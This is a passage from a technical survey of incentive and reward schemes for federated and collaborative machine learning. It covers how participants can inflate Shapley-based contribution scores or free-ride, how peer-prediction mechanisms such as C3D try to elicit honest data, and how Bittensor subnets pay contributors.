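A server can offer influence over the joint model as an incentive, instead of money or weaker models. *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) does this for participants that jointly fine-tune a language model. Each participant trains a small add-on to the frozen model (a technique called LoRA) and chooses how much noise to add before uploading it. Everyone receives the same joint model, but the server gives more weight to less noisy uploads, so the model better fits the tasks of the participants who sent them.

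The server estimates how much noise each participant added from the uploads, without asking the participants. For each participant, it finds the main directions in which the others' uploads vary, and treats any part of that participant's upload outside those directions as noise. It then makes the weights inversely proportional to the estimated noise. If three participants have noise levels of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, their weights are 77%, 15% and 8%.

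Kou and colleagues tested this with ten simulated participants and two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT2-Large. Each participant valued both accuracy and privacy, and learned by trial and error which of four noise levels suited it best. When sorting news stories into four topics, TinyLlama reached 75.2% accuracy. Two methods that ignore noise reached 24.6% and 22.6%, no better than guessing. Since the average noise was the same for all three, the gain over these two methods must come from giving noisy uploads less weight, not from persuading participants to give up privacy. The best competing method, which rewards participants for reducing noise, reached 53.5%.

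Competition for influence seems to make participants give up some privacy. When the number of participants rose from 6 to 14, average noise with TinyLlama fell from 60% to 51% of the maximum, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 78.6%. When participants valued privacy much more highly, TinyLlama's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 30.7%.

The noise estimates were within 1% of the true levels on average. But the method treats anything in an upload that the others lack as noise, so it could penalise a hospital with rare data, as the cosine method does. The server must also see each upload separately, which secure aggregation prevents, so members of a federation using the method would have to rely on noise alone to protect their data from the server.

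## How participants inflate their measured contribution

When a score determines pay, participants can try to raise their score instead of improving the model. They can lie about who they are, which data they train on, or how they produced the update they send.

### Joining twice

Suppose hospital A registers a second time under the name of a subsidiary clinic and uses the same scans in both accounts. The joint model gets no better, so its utility is still 34. But the Shapley value averages over the orders of arrival, and of A's and B's overlapping scans, whichever arrive first add 20 points and the others add 4. With one account each, A comes first in half of the orders. With two accounts, A comes first in two thirds of them:

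A's total = 2/3 × 20 + 1/3 × 4 = 14.67

B's value = 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 4 = 9.33

C still gets 10. If the hospitals are dividing €34,000, A gains €2,667 at B's expense. With ten accounts, A would get 18.5 and B 5.5. B can recover its share by opening as many accounts as A, so when one participant cheats, honest participants have a reason to do the same.

Duplicating records inside a single account doesn't have this effect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it left Shapley scores roughly unchanged. A can also gain nearly as much without exact copies by putting half of its scans in each account, if half of them train almost as good a model as all of them.

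### Discounts for similar data

Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, proposed discounting the Shapley value of any dataset that resembles others on sale:

discounted value = Shapley value × exp(−λ × sum of similarities to all other datasets)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 (identical). If λ is ln 2, the setting in their theorem, each identical dataset elsewhere in the market halves a dataset's value. Suppose two sellers offer identical data. Without the discount, each gets half of the revenue, but a seller that registers its data twice gets two thirds. With the discount, an honest seller gets a quarter and one that registers twice gets a sixth, so copying reduces its share. But even when both sellers are honest, half of the revenue goes to nobody.

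Agarwal and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when accounts are anonymous, because no rule can then both pay out all the revenue and make copying unprofitable. Suppose three accounts offer identical data. They might belong to three honest sellers, or to two sellers, one of whom registered twice. That seller would have earned at most half the revenue with a single account, so to make copying unprofitable, the two accounts can earn at most a quarter each. The server can't tell which accounts share an owner, so it must apply the same limit to all three, which leaves at least a quarter of the revenue unpaid. Each further account halves the limit, so ten honest sellers with identical data could get at most 2% of the revenue between them.

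The table shows what happens to A and B under four rules when A registers twice. For the discount, A's and B's data have a similarity of 0.8, and C's data resemble no one else's.

| Rule | A with one account | A with two accounts | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 12 | 14.7 | 12 | 9.3 |
| Shapley value with discount | 6.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| Banzhaf value | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
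| Leave-one-out value | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The discount cuts A's and B's values by more than two fifths even when both are honest. It also doesn't stop sabotage, because B loses more than A does when A opens a second account.

*Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists the Banzhaf value among the rules that resist copying. But if a federation rescales the Banzhaf values to fit a fixed budget, copying raises A's share from 35% to 40%, because it lowers B's value. The same paper proposes a *Robust Shapley value*, which reduces the weights in the Shapley formula. It keeps symmetry, the null player condition and additivity, but may pay out less than the full amount. Measures that give more weight to what a participant adds to medium and large coalitions are generally harder to exploit by copying. The leave-one-out value is the extreme case. Copying reduces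 A's score to zero, but two honest hospitals with identical data would also get nothing.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the similarity discount as a heuristic. The discount is also hard to apply in a federation, where the server cannot compare datasets. The server could compare updates instead, but A could make its two accounts look different by training each on different scans.

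Some reward rules make extra accounts more profitable than others do. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule that pays in proportion to a quality score with one that pays everyone above a threshold equally. The threshold rule protects privacy because participants can prove cryptographically that their scores pass without revealing them. Suppose 20 honest participants score 75 out of 100 on average, and one cheat runs ten accounts that each score 50, just enough to pass. The cheat gets 25% of the money under the proportional rule and 33% under the threshold rule.

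Hospitals that sign a contract with one another would probably notice if one of them joined twice. Joining under several identities is a bigger danger in open networks, where anyone can register under a new cryptographic key.

### Misreporting data during retraining

To calculate exact Shapley values, participants have to train a model for every coalition, and nobody can check which data they use. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a participant can exploit this to inflate their measured contribution. This doesn't harm the joint model, which has already been trained.

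The attack works when the federation scores parts of each hospital's data separately, for example to decide which parts to use next time. Suppose A's scans come in two halves, A1 and A2, and either half trains as good a model as both. A's score is the sum of the values of the two halves. Under any linear measure, meaning one that satisfies additivity, this score is a weighted sum of the utilities of all the coalitions. The Shapley value gives these weights to some of the models that A helps to train:

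| Data used to train the model | Weight in A's score | What A wants |
|---|---|---|
| A1 only | +1/6 | a better model |
| A1 and B | 0 | no preference |
| A1, A2 and B | +1/6 | a better model |
| A1, B and C | −1/6 | a worse model |

The last weight is negative because the server uses that model as the baseline for judging A2. When the server asks for a model without A2, A can train on wrong labels to lower the model's utility from 34 to 22. A2 then seems to be worth 12 points. If A does the same for the model without A1, A's score rises from 14.67 to 18.67, and B and C together lose four points.

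Leave-one-out values are even easier to inflate. Either half of A's scans can replace the other, so each has a true leave-one-out value of 0. The attack raises each half's measured value to 12.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues tested the attack with three simulated companies that each held three or four blocks of data. In each of 90 runs, one company chosen at random cheated. The companies predicted apartment rents using records from different regions, and identified likely bank customers using different information about the same people. They also predicted diabetes using data divided in both ways. In the rent task, the cheating company could also improve a model by using all its data when the server had asked for only one block.

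| Average rise in the cheat's score | Rents | Bank customers | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Leave-one-out value | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley (a reweighted Shapley value) | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's introduction describes the rise in leave-one-out values as four orders of magnitude, but 53,265% is a rise of about 530 times, which is closer to three orders of magnitude. Honest leave-one-out values are often close to zero, so even a moderate absolute gain is a very large percentage increase. The attack also led the federation to choose worse data. Training on the two blocks of rental data with the highest Shapley values gave 89.9% accuracy with honest reports and 83.5% after the attack.

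#### Truth-Shapley

Zheng, Cai and colleagues prove which linear measures are safe from this attack. A participant's score must not depend on any model trained on only part of its data. Where a model uses all of its data, a better model must never lower its score or raise the others' combined score. Truth-Shapley meets the condition by working in two steps:

1. It calculates an ordinary Shapley value for each participant, treating the participant's whole dataset as one unit.
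2. It divides that value among the participant's blocks with a second Shapley calculation, in which a set of blocks is worth whatever the participant would have scored by contributing only those.

In the example, A's score is 12 and each half gets 6. Training badly on A1 alone might change how A's 12 points are split between the halves, but not the total. Training badly on all of A's data would lower A's score.

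Truth-Shapley keeps efficiency and additivity, but it keeps symmetry and a version of the null player condition only among whole participants and among blocks of the same participant. Suppose A holds two blocks, B holds one, and any one of the three blocks is enough to train the same model, worth 20 points. The ordinary Shapley value would give each block 6.67 points. Truth-Shapley would give A and B 10 points each, so each of A's blocks would get 5 and B's block would get 10.

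Truth-Shapley guarantees that honest reporting gives a participant the highest expected score, given its own beliefs about what the others will report. This holds even if the others are dishonest, but the participant must believe that its full, real dataset would train the best model, which would be false if it had obtained a copy of the test set. Truth-Shapley also doesn't protect against false identities. Between participants it is the ordinary Shapley value, so A would still raise its score from 12 to 14.67 by registering twice.

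The zeros in the table follow from the theorem, because the simulated cheat changed its data only where the weights made that profitable, and under Truth-Shapley they never do. The experiments are more useful for showing that Truth-Shapley chose data about as well as the ordinary Shapley value when everyone was honest. With four blocks, accuracy was 91.2% against 91.1% for the rents and 73.6% against 73.4% for diabetes. Truth-Shapley also needs fewer models, 175 instead of 4,095 for three participants with four blocks each.

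Many federations don't need this protection. If a federation scores each hospital only as a whole, the Shapley value already gives a positive weight to every model the hospital helps train. Methods that rebuild coalitions from stored updates don't require retraining, but they depend on the updates being genuine.

### Fake updates

A participant can avoid the work of training by sending numbers that look like an update. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) and Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2021) studied such free-riders. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes two of their tricks. The simplest is to return the joint model unchanged, which amounts to an update of zeros. A more convincing one is to send the difference between the joint models of two earlier rounds. If a parameter rose from 0.50 to 0.56 in the last round, the free-rider reports a change of 0.06. This is the average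 of all participants' updates from that round, so it resembles honest work.

Random noise can earn a good score. Sendros and colleagues simulated 30 participants learning to recognise handwritten digits, with ten training in each of 20 rounds. Of the five that cheated, two sent zeros, two sent noise and one resent old updates. The server scored each update by its cosine similarity to the average of the round's ten updates.

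Noise should score close to zero, because a random direction among about 44,000 parameters is almost at right angles to any other. But the noise is itself a tenth of the average, so:

score of the noise ≈ length of the noise / (10 × length of the average update)

The noise always had a length of about 2.1. In round 2, the average update had a length of 1.73, and the noise scored 0.12. By round 20, the model was hardly changing. The length of the average update had shrunk to 0.33, and the noise scored 0.64. Honest participants' scores fell from 0.72 in the first five rounds to 0.28 in the last five.

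The five participants who sent noise made up 17% of the group. They received 10% of the rewards under proportional pay and 25% under the threshold rule, averaged over three runs. In one run, only they passed the threshold in the last four rounds, so they received all the rewards in those rounds. Sendros and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic flaw in the threshold system. Its proofs were not tied to the score that the server had calculated, so a participant could have proved that an invented score passed.

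The server can remove the noise senders' advantage by comparing each update with the average of the others. This comparison would not catch a free-rider that sends last round's average, since that average points in roughly the same direction as honest updates.

### How well scores detect free-riders

Ukaye, Tastan and colleagues tested whether four contribution scores could identify a free-rider who had only a few classes of images, all common among the other participants. In a harder version, one honest participant held rare classes. The table gives the probability that the free-rider scored below an honest participant on CIFAR-10, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

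| Score | One free-rider | Free-rider and a participant with rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| With a test set (CFFL) | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Cosine (CGSV) | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Class-by-class cosine (ShapFed) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Class probing (CELM) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cosine score detected the free-rider very well until an honest specialist joined. The free-rider then nearly always outscored honest participants. On clothing images, the cosine score fell only from 1.00 to 0.79. CELM ranked the free-rider last every time, but a server still has to choose a cut-off for flagging participants. Averaged over the cut-offs tested, CELM wrongly flagged 8% to 11% of honest participants in the harder version.

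Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues tested a free-rider that duplicated a handful of records until its dataset reached average size. A score based only on dataset size would miss it, but their scores identified it among five participants with high accuracy from the middle of training onwards. The free-riders in these tests trained honestly on uninformative data, so the results don't show whether the scores would detect a forged update.

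A participant can also contribute honestly at first and free-ride later. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) addresses this problem. Scores that carry over from earlier rounds are slow to reflect the change. If the old score keeps 95% of the weight in each round, as in CGSV, a participant whose new scores drop to zero still has 60% of its old score ten rounds later.

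### How well scores detect sabotage

Pejo and colleagues tested whether scores could identify a saboteur among five participants with similar data. The saboteur trained on wrong labels in one test and reversed its update in the other. They compared GTG-Shapley with *adaptive weighting*, a method based on the angle between each update and the combined one.

| Average share of the credit | Honest participants | Saboteur |
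|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, adaptive weighting | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| Wrong labels, GTG-Shapley | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| Reversed update, adaptive weighting | 21.4% | 14.5% |

Adaptive weighting gave the saboteur the lowest share in both tests, and the shares it assigned varied by only about 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points between runs. GTG-Shapley shares varied by around four points, so a single run could not identify the saboteur. When the server used Zeno, an aggregation rule that discards suspicious updates, GTG-Shapley gave the saboteur with wrong labels a 21.0% share, more than any honest participant received. Zeno had presumably limited the damage so well that GTG-Shapley could not detect it.

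Reliable detection doesn't make adaptive weighting a good basis for pay. It gave the saboteur with wrong labels over nine tenths as much weight as an honest participant. Like the cosine score, it also relies on agreement with the majority. The participants in this test all had similar data.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the same kind of sabotage with nine participants under secure aggregation. Their two scores gave the participant with wrong labels the lowest score more often than the cosine and leave-one-out scores did, and almost as often as round-by-round Shapley values did.

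### Updates designed to score well

Pejo and colleagues also simulated a participant that calculates the update that would give it the highest score. It knows the server's test set and sees everyone else's updates before sending its own, perhaps because it runs the server or intercepts the traffic. On census records divided evenly among five participants, cheating in every round tested raised the participant's GTG-Shapley score by 236% on average. When the participants' data differed, the rise was 39%. Leave-one-out scores again rose much more in relative terms, by 2,120% and 3,862% respectively.

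The attack also made the joint model better on the test set. Pejo and colleagues therefore question whether it is an attack, and suggest that the participant deserves its higher score. That suggestion is too generous, because the participant tuned its update to the cases the server uses for scoring. A hospital could do the same without improving diagnosis for new patients.

In a second attack, a participant tries to lower a rival's score. The attack needs only 1% to 3% of the test set. It worked best when the rival's data were unusual, but it lowered the attacker's own score more than the rival's. Repeating it over many rounds also damaged the joint model so much that the other participants would notice.

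A participant can inflate a cosine score with less knowledge. In the ACE attack, published in 2024, a participant predicts the next joint model and sends an update that points towards it, without training on good data. Pejo and colleagues note that anomaly detectors can miss such updates because they look for harmful ones. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) lists ACE as a threat without a defence. It also concludes that no method fully prevents free-riding when participants hold different information about the same people.

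### Cheating that leaves no evidence

All of these scores depend only on what participants submit, so participants that submit the same thing get the same score. Suppose B stops labelling scans and A secretly shares its labelled scans with B. The joint model's utility falls to 30, and the Shapley value gives A, B and C 10 each. B is paid as much as C for scans that A labelled. The server can't treat B differently, because an honest hospital with the same kinds of patients as A could have submitted the same updates. Comparing participants doesn't help either. The comparison rule in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) heavily penalised reversed updates, but two hospitals that share their scans agree with each other perfectly.

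A score also cannot show what data a participant held back. If hospital A has 6,000 labelled scans but trains on only 3,000, its update looks like that of a hospital with 3,000 in total. To tell the two apart, the federation needs evidence from outside training, such as an audit of A's records.

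## Rewarding honest data by comparing it with other participants' data

Audits are expensive, and a server that cannot see participants' records has no true answers to check their reports against, but it can compare the reports with each other. Economists call this *peer prediction*. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005 to get honest reports where nobody can verify them. A participant earns more the better its report predicts another participant's report. If the others report honestly, its own observation is its best clue to what they saw, so it does best by reporting honestly too.

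### Estimating an average

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, apply the idea to a simple learning problem in which participants can collect as little data as they like and submit whatever they like. Suppose four hospitals want to know the average recovery time after an operation. Recovery times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 days, and following up one patient costs 0.01, in the same unit as the squared error. Each hospital wants to keep its penalty low:

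penalty = 100 / records used + 0.01 × records collected

| Arrangement for four hospitals | Records each collects | Penalty for each |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | 100 | 2 |
| All share, and collect what is best for the group | 50 | 1 |
| All share, and each acts selfishly | 25 | 1.25 |

The second arrangement isn't stable, because a hospital that collects nothing while the others collect 50 records each still gets 150 records, and its penalty falls from 1 to 0.67. Requiring 50 records from everyone doesn't help, since a hospital can invent 50 numbers, receive the real records and leave the invented ones out of its calculation. It can also follow up a few patients, fit a bell curve to their data and draw the rest from the curve, which would get past a simple check for fakes.

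The scheme that Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy propose is called C3D, for "Cross-Check and Corrupt based on Difference". It uses degraded data as the penalty, much as other schemes use degraded models. For each hospital, the server does the following:

1. It draws a random sample of the other hospitals' records, as large as the dataset the hospital is supposed to submit, and returns this sample unchanged.
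2. It compares the average of the hospital's own submission with the average of the sample.
3. It adds random noise to all the other records before returning them. The variance of the noise is proportional to the square of the difference between the two averages.

The server also tells the hospital how much noise it added, so the hospital can give the noisy records less weight.

C3D adds noise only when there are more than four participants. With four or fewer it pools the data, so the four hospitals each collect 25 records and have a penalty of 1.25. With 16 hospitals, each is again supposed to collect 25 records, and it gets 25 of the others' records clean and 350 with noise. If the average of the data it submits differs from the clean records' average by one day, the noisy records are worth about as much as 244 clean ones. If the difference is five days, they are worth about 29. A hospital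 that collects only five records and pads its submission to 25 has a penalty of at least 1.28, compared with 0.89 for an honest hospital.

| Participants | Working alone | Best for the group | Pooling, each acts selfishly (average) | C3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.01 | 0.39 |

Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy prove that honest collection and reporting is a Nash equilibrium, that no participant does worse than they would alone, and that the total penalty is at most twice the minimum. Much of the gap between the total penalty and the minimum comes from noise that honest hospitals receive, because two honest samples of 25 patients typically differ by almost three days.

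The waste disappears or nearly disappears if participants have fewer ways to cheat. If regulation rules out invented records, requiring a minimum contribution is enough to reach the group's best outcome. If participants have to use the server's estimate unchanged, as when a company installs a model directly on people's phones, the total can come as close to the minimum as the designer likes.

### Comparing whole distributions

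Averages are a narrow basis for comparison, and C3D's exact guarantee relies on the bell curve. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* compares whole distributions instead, using an idea from a statistical test of the 1920s. The test asks what share of each dataset lies below a given value, for many values. The new scheme turns this into a prediction task. For a hospital that submits blood pressure readings, the server works as follows:

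1. It pools the other hospitals' readings and draws one at random, say 130.
2. It finds the share of the remaining readings that are 130 or lower, say 40%.
3. It calculates the best possible prediction of that share from the hospital's own submission, the drawn reading and a *prior*, a public statement of which distributions are plausible. Say the prediction is 46%.
4. The hospital's loss is the squared difference, (0.46 − 0.40)² = 0.0036.

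The loss is always between 0 and 1, and a smaller loss earns a larger reward. For text or images, the server first uses a neural network to turn each record into several hundred numbers, then computes a loss for each number and averages them.

The server makes the best use of the submission in step 3, so a hospital can only worsen the prediction by changing its data. Standard tests lack this step, and participants can exploit that. Suppose a hospital has two patients, who both recovered. The prior carries as much weight as two recoveries and two failures, so the hospital's best estimate of the general recovery rate is four out of six, or 67%. A test that compares recovery rates would penalize it for reporting 100%. If it invents one patient who did not recover, it can report 67% and expect a better score. The Cramér-von Mises scheme makes this correction itself. Leaving aside the single drawn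 record, it predicts 67% from the two real patients, but only 57% if the hospital adds the invented one.

The paper's simulations show the same weakness. For yes-or-no data, each of three standard tests rewarded at least one way of inventing records. With bell-curve data, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions, rewarded a participant for inserting fake values between its real ones. The new scheme penalised fake data in every case.

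#### The reward for more data

Honest participants also do better with more data, because more records allow a better prediction. For continuous measurements, an honest participant's expected loss is at most:

(1/6) × (1 / own records + 1 / other participants' records)

If the others hold 1,000 records, this limit is 0.0018 for a hospital with 100 records and 0.0003 for one with 1,000. When the scheme buys existing data, a seller gives up a fraction of its budget share equal to its loss. With a share of €30,000 and losses at the limit, the first hospital gives up €55 and the second €10, so 900 extra records earn only €45.

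Another version pays participants to collect new data and scales up the deduction until the last record is worth its cost. If a record costs €10, the buyer wants 100 from each hospital, and the loss falls at the rate above, the maximum payment to each hospital has to be about €600,000. By contrast, in *Distributed Estimation in the Presence of Strategic Data Sources* (2019), Chen, Ghavidel and colleagues designed payments that on average only cover the sources' costs, for measurements that follow known bell curves.

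In the federated version, participants receive models instead of money. The server trains each participant's model on a random part of the others' data, and participants with a smaller loss get a larger part. On average, an honest participant's model is worth the midpoint between a model trained on its own data and one trained on everyone else's. If those two models are worth 78 and 90, the participant gets a model worth 84 on average.

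#### Doing without the prior

Nobody can write down a sensible prior for photographs, and the calculation in step 3 can be very slow. The paper therefore offers a simpler version, in which the server splits the others' records into a single drawn record, a comparison set and an optional set that it adds to the participant's own data. The prediction is the share of the enlarged dataset that lies below the drawn value.

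The paper proves that this version is approximately truthful and that the possible gain from lying shrinks as data accumulate. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an honest participant's expected loss is already within the stated margin and no loss can be negative, so lying could not reduce the expected loss by more than that margin.

The evidence for this version therefore comes mainly from experiments. In these, one participant added as many fake records as it had real ones, while the others were honest. It generated fake questions with Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, and fake flower photographs with a small diffusion model.

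| Data | Real records held | Loss if honest | Loss with fakes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about articles | 500 | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| Questions about articles | 2,500 | 0.00003 | 0.0005 |
| Flower photographs | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0032 |

Faking raised the loss every time, but the three standard tests also detected these fakes, so the experiments don't show an advantage for the new scheme. Larger generators would probably produce more convincing fakes. The penalties are also small. With a maximum payment of €30,000, a cheating participant would lose €24, €14 and €90 in the three rows.

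### Buying from two sellers

*Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a market in which buyers want to know an average, sellers collect the data, and a broker passes on exactly what the buyers pay. The broker asks the cheapest seller for all the records but one and the second-cheapest for the last one, because having one seller collect everything would cost least but leave nothing to compare the data with. Each seller's payment and the buyers' prices fall as the squared difference between the two sellers' averages grows.

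A single record is enough to keep the first seller honest on average, but it makes the payments very volatile. Suppose the standard deviation is again 10 and the cheapest seller collects 100 records at €1 each. The formula adds €10,100 to its payment and subtracts €100 times the squared difference. For honest sellers these cancel out on average. But the comparison record will often be 10 or 20 away from the truth, and a difference of 20 costs the seller €40,000. The payment has a standard deviation of about €14,000, for work that cost €100, and the seller may end up owing the broker money. If several sellers share the lowest cost, splitting the work evenly between them makes the payments less volatile.

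Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that the usual guarantees for honest reporting cover only the expected score, which is enough only for participants who value every extra point equally. Most sellers who dislike risk would refuse such terms. For yes-or-no reports, the paper proposes a scheme with a stronger guarantee.

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy also prove that no scheme in their setting can make honest collection the best choice whatever the other sellers do, unless nobody collects anything. If the others invent their data by drawing it from a bell curve of their choice, the last seller can draw from the same curve for free. The broker can't distinguish the result from real data on a population with that average, so the seller would gain nothing by paying to collect real data.

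### Participants with different costs

C3D assumes that records cost everyone the same. *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In one example, three participants have costs of 0.033, 0.066 and 0.1 per record. The total penalty is lowest if the first participant collects all the data, about 95 records. The other two would then have penalties of only 1.05 each, instead of 5.1 and 6.3 alone. But the first participant would leave, because its penalty would be 4.2, compared with 3.6 alone.

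Clinton and colleagues take as their baseline the lowest total penalty that leaves nobody worse off than working alone. At this baseline, the participant with the lowest costs collects most of the data, so the server has little to check its records against. Their scheme moves some of the collection to participants with higher costs, which makes the data more expensive but lets the server verify it. When there is enough data to check everyone, the total penalty is at most eight times the baseline. Otherwise it can be √m times the baseline for m participants, and they prove that in the worst case no scheme has an equilibrium that does much better.

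The baseline may also seem unfair, since the participant with the lowest costs gains nothing from joining. The scheme can instead start from a division based on bargaining theory, in which everybody gains something and the total is higher.

### Competitors who want to mislead each other

So far participants have cheated only to save effort, but competitors such as drug companies or banks may also gain when a rival's model gets worse. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models participants that each want a small error for themselves and a large one for the others. Each submits an average of its data, possibly distorted, and receives the average of all the submissions. It can subtract its own distortion from the result, so distorting doesn't make its own estimate less accurate. As long as the others give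 the result any weight, it gains by distorting more. There is therefore no equilibrium with limited distortion, and collaboration is useless.

One remedy is to fine each participant C times the squared distance between its submission and the overall average. The server divides each fine equally among the other participants. Suppose one of ten competitors adds noise with a variance of 100 to its submission. The noise raises each rival's expected squared error by 1, which the cheat counts as a gain of 1. It also raises the cheat's expected net fine by 80C, so honesty is an equilibrium if C is above 1/80. Honest participants also pay fines, because their samples differ by chance, but on average they get the same amount back.

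When payments aren't possible, the server can send participants a noisier average the further their submissions are from the others'. This works only if participants use the average, because one that relied entirely on its own data could submit unlimited noise without being harmed by the noisier average. Dorner and colleagues originally overlooked this case. They found the gap while using a language model to translate their results into Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and added the missing condition.

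When a model is trained over many rounds, large enough fines provably limit how much noise a rational participant adds, whatever the others do. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for sellers, because participants here can only add noise to an update they have computed, not invent one.

Dorner and colleagues then simulated training on FEMNIST handwriting and on Twitter messages, with a third of the participants adding noise. Without fines, the noisy group benefited from the damage its noise caused. With high enough fines, it did best by adding almost no noise. When everyone was honest on FEMNIST, 90% of participants paid less than 0.006 on average, while heavy noise raised the joint model's loss by 0.042. The researchers set the noise levels themselves, so the experiment shows which level would have been best for the noisy group, not what real competitors would choose.

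Competitors may also misstate how much data they have. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proposes a contract under which a trusted body receives every firm's records and decides how many records each firm gets back. Under this contract, no firm can gain by misreporting how much data it has.

### Comparing the signs of updates

Most of these schemes need the records themselves. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* needs only the sign of each number in an update, which shows whether a participant wants a parameter to rise or fall. The server can't simply pay two participants for every matching sign, because both could report "rise" everywhere and match perfectly. It therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

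payment = rate of matches on the same parameter − rate of matches on different parameters

Suppose each participant's sign is right 60% of the time, and rises and falls are equally common. Two honest participants match on 52% of the shared parameters and on 50% of unrelated pairs, so they earn the difference, 0.02 per parameter. A participant that sends random signs earns nothing, and one that reverses its signs loses 0.02. If both participants always report "rise", they match on all shared parameters and all unrelated pairs, so they earn nothing.

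An older rule, Correlated Agreement, uses everyone's reports to estimate which pairs of answers tend to occur together, and pays participants whose answers form those pairs. It can therefore treat a saboteur's reversed answers as matching the others' normal ones, and pay the saboteur in full. The newer rule avoids this, but it needs more than half of the participants to be honest, because a group that reversed every sign would agree with each other just as well as an honest group.

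The researchers used the rule in a factory's circuit board inspection system with five participants and 672 images, where it paid the participant with poor data less than the others. They also tested it on participants fine-tuning language models for general text, finance, medicine and code. Honest participants earned the most in every area, and free-riders that sent zeros or random numbers earned about zero. The rule would probably not catch a free-rider that sent back the previous round's joint update.

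### When agreement is not honesty

#### Other equilibria

Except for the result on noise in many-round training, all these guarantees assume that the other participants are honest. Truth-Shapley does not need this assumption. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that under peer prediction, honesty is one equilibrium among many, and equilibria in which the reports contain no information can pay at least as well. C3D has a harmless example of an equilibrium other than honesty, in which every hospital adds the same constant to its records and subtracts it from the final estimate.

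People also don't always choose the honest equilibrium. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants told the truth more often for fixed pay than for peer-prediction pay. However, the task took little effort, and the organisers told participants only the payments, not that honesty was an equilibrium.

Many schemes also assume that all participants share the same prior. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which uses peer prediction to evaluate language models, calls this unrealistic assumption the biggest barrier to practical use. It proves that a large and diverse pool of participants can make up for differences in priors.

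#### Collusion

No payment rule can prevent collusion among all participants. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) explains that if they can all coordinate and share their earnings, they will submit whatever brings in the most money, regardless of the truth. Collusion by smaller groups is easier to resist. In C3D with 16 hospitals, the server checks each hospital against 25 records drawn from 375, and a single accomplice supplies on average fewer than two of the 25. The market with two sellers lacks this protection, so if both report the same invented average, the deduction is zero and the first seller keeps the whole €10,100.

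A participant with several accounts can collude with itself, and it can coordinate them perfectly.

#### Unusual data and shared mistakes

The comparisons also assume that everyone samples the same population. If a children's hospital joins the 16 and its patients recover five days faster, C3D treats it like a hospital that invented its records, and most of what it receives is noise. Dorner and colleagues allow participants' true averages to differ, but only at random. The fines would then still cancel out on average before anyone knows who is unusual, but a hospital that is permanently different would pay a fine in every project.

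Comparing participants' data can also reward a mistake that everybody shares. If all the hospitals use scanners with the same fault, their data agree and the scheme rewards them, while a hospital with a correct scanner would lose money. Dorner and colleagues cite a proof that peer prediction elicits common knowledge, which is not necessarily the truth.

Agreement with other participants' data also doesn't measure how useful the data is. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* warns that these schemes may not reward participants fairly, because they don't value everyone's data by the same measure. The Cramér-von Mises payments are an extreme case, since they pay an honest hospital with 1,000 records almost the same as one with 100.

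#### What the server has to see

C3D and the Cramér-von Mises scheme work on the submitted records, which federated learning is meant to keep with the participants. Participants could run the neural network themselves and send only the resulting numbers, but these can also reveal information about patients. Dorner and colleagues' fines require each participant's update in every round, and the sign-based rule requires every sign, but secure aggregation hides both from the server.

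## Open training runs that pay for contributions

Some language-model projects let strangers join anonymously over the internet and pay them in cryptocurrency according to a score. These contributors can't audit one another the way hospitals that have signed a contract can. The projects test reward schemes with real money more directly than any others do. The best-documented ones run on Bittensor, a blockchain network whose token, TAO, trades on public exchanges.

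### How Bittensor divides new tokens

In March 2026, Bittensor had 128 subnets, each a small market for one kind of AI work, such as language modelling or image generation. Maymin (2026), who co-owns a project on the network, explains how they divide the money in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*. Participants called *miners* do the work, and *validators* score it. The network creates new tokens for each subnet and gives 41% to the miners according to their scores, 41% to the validators and 18% to the subnet's owner.

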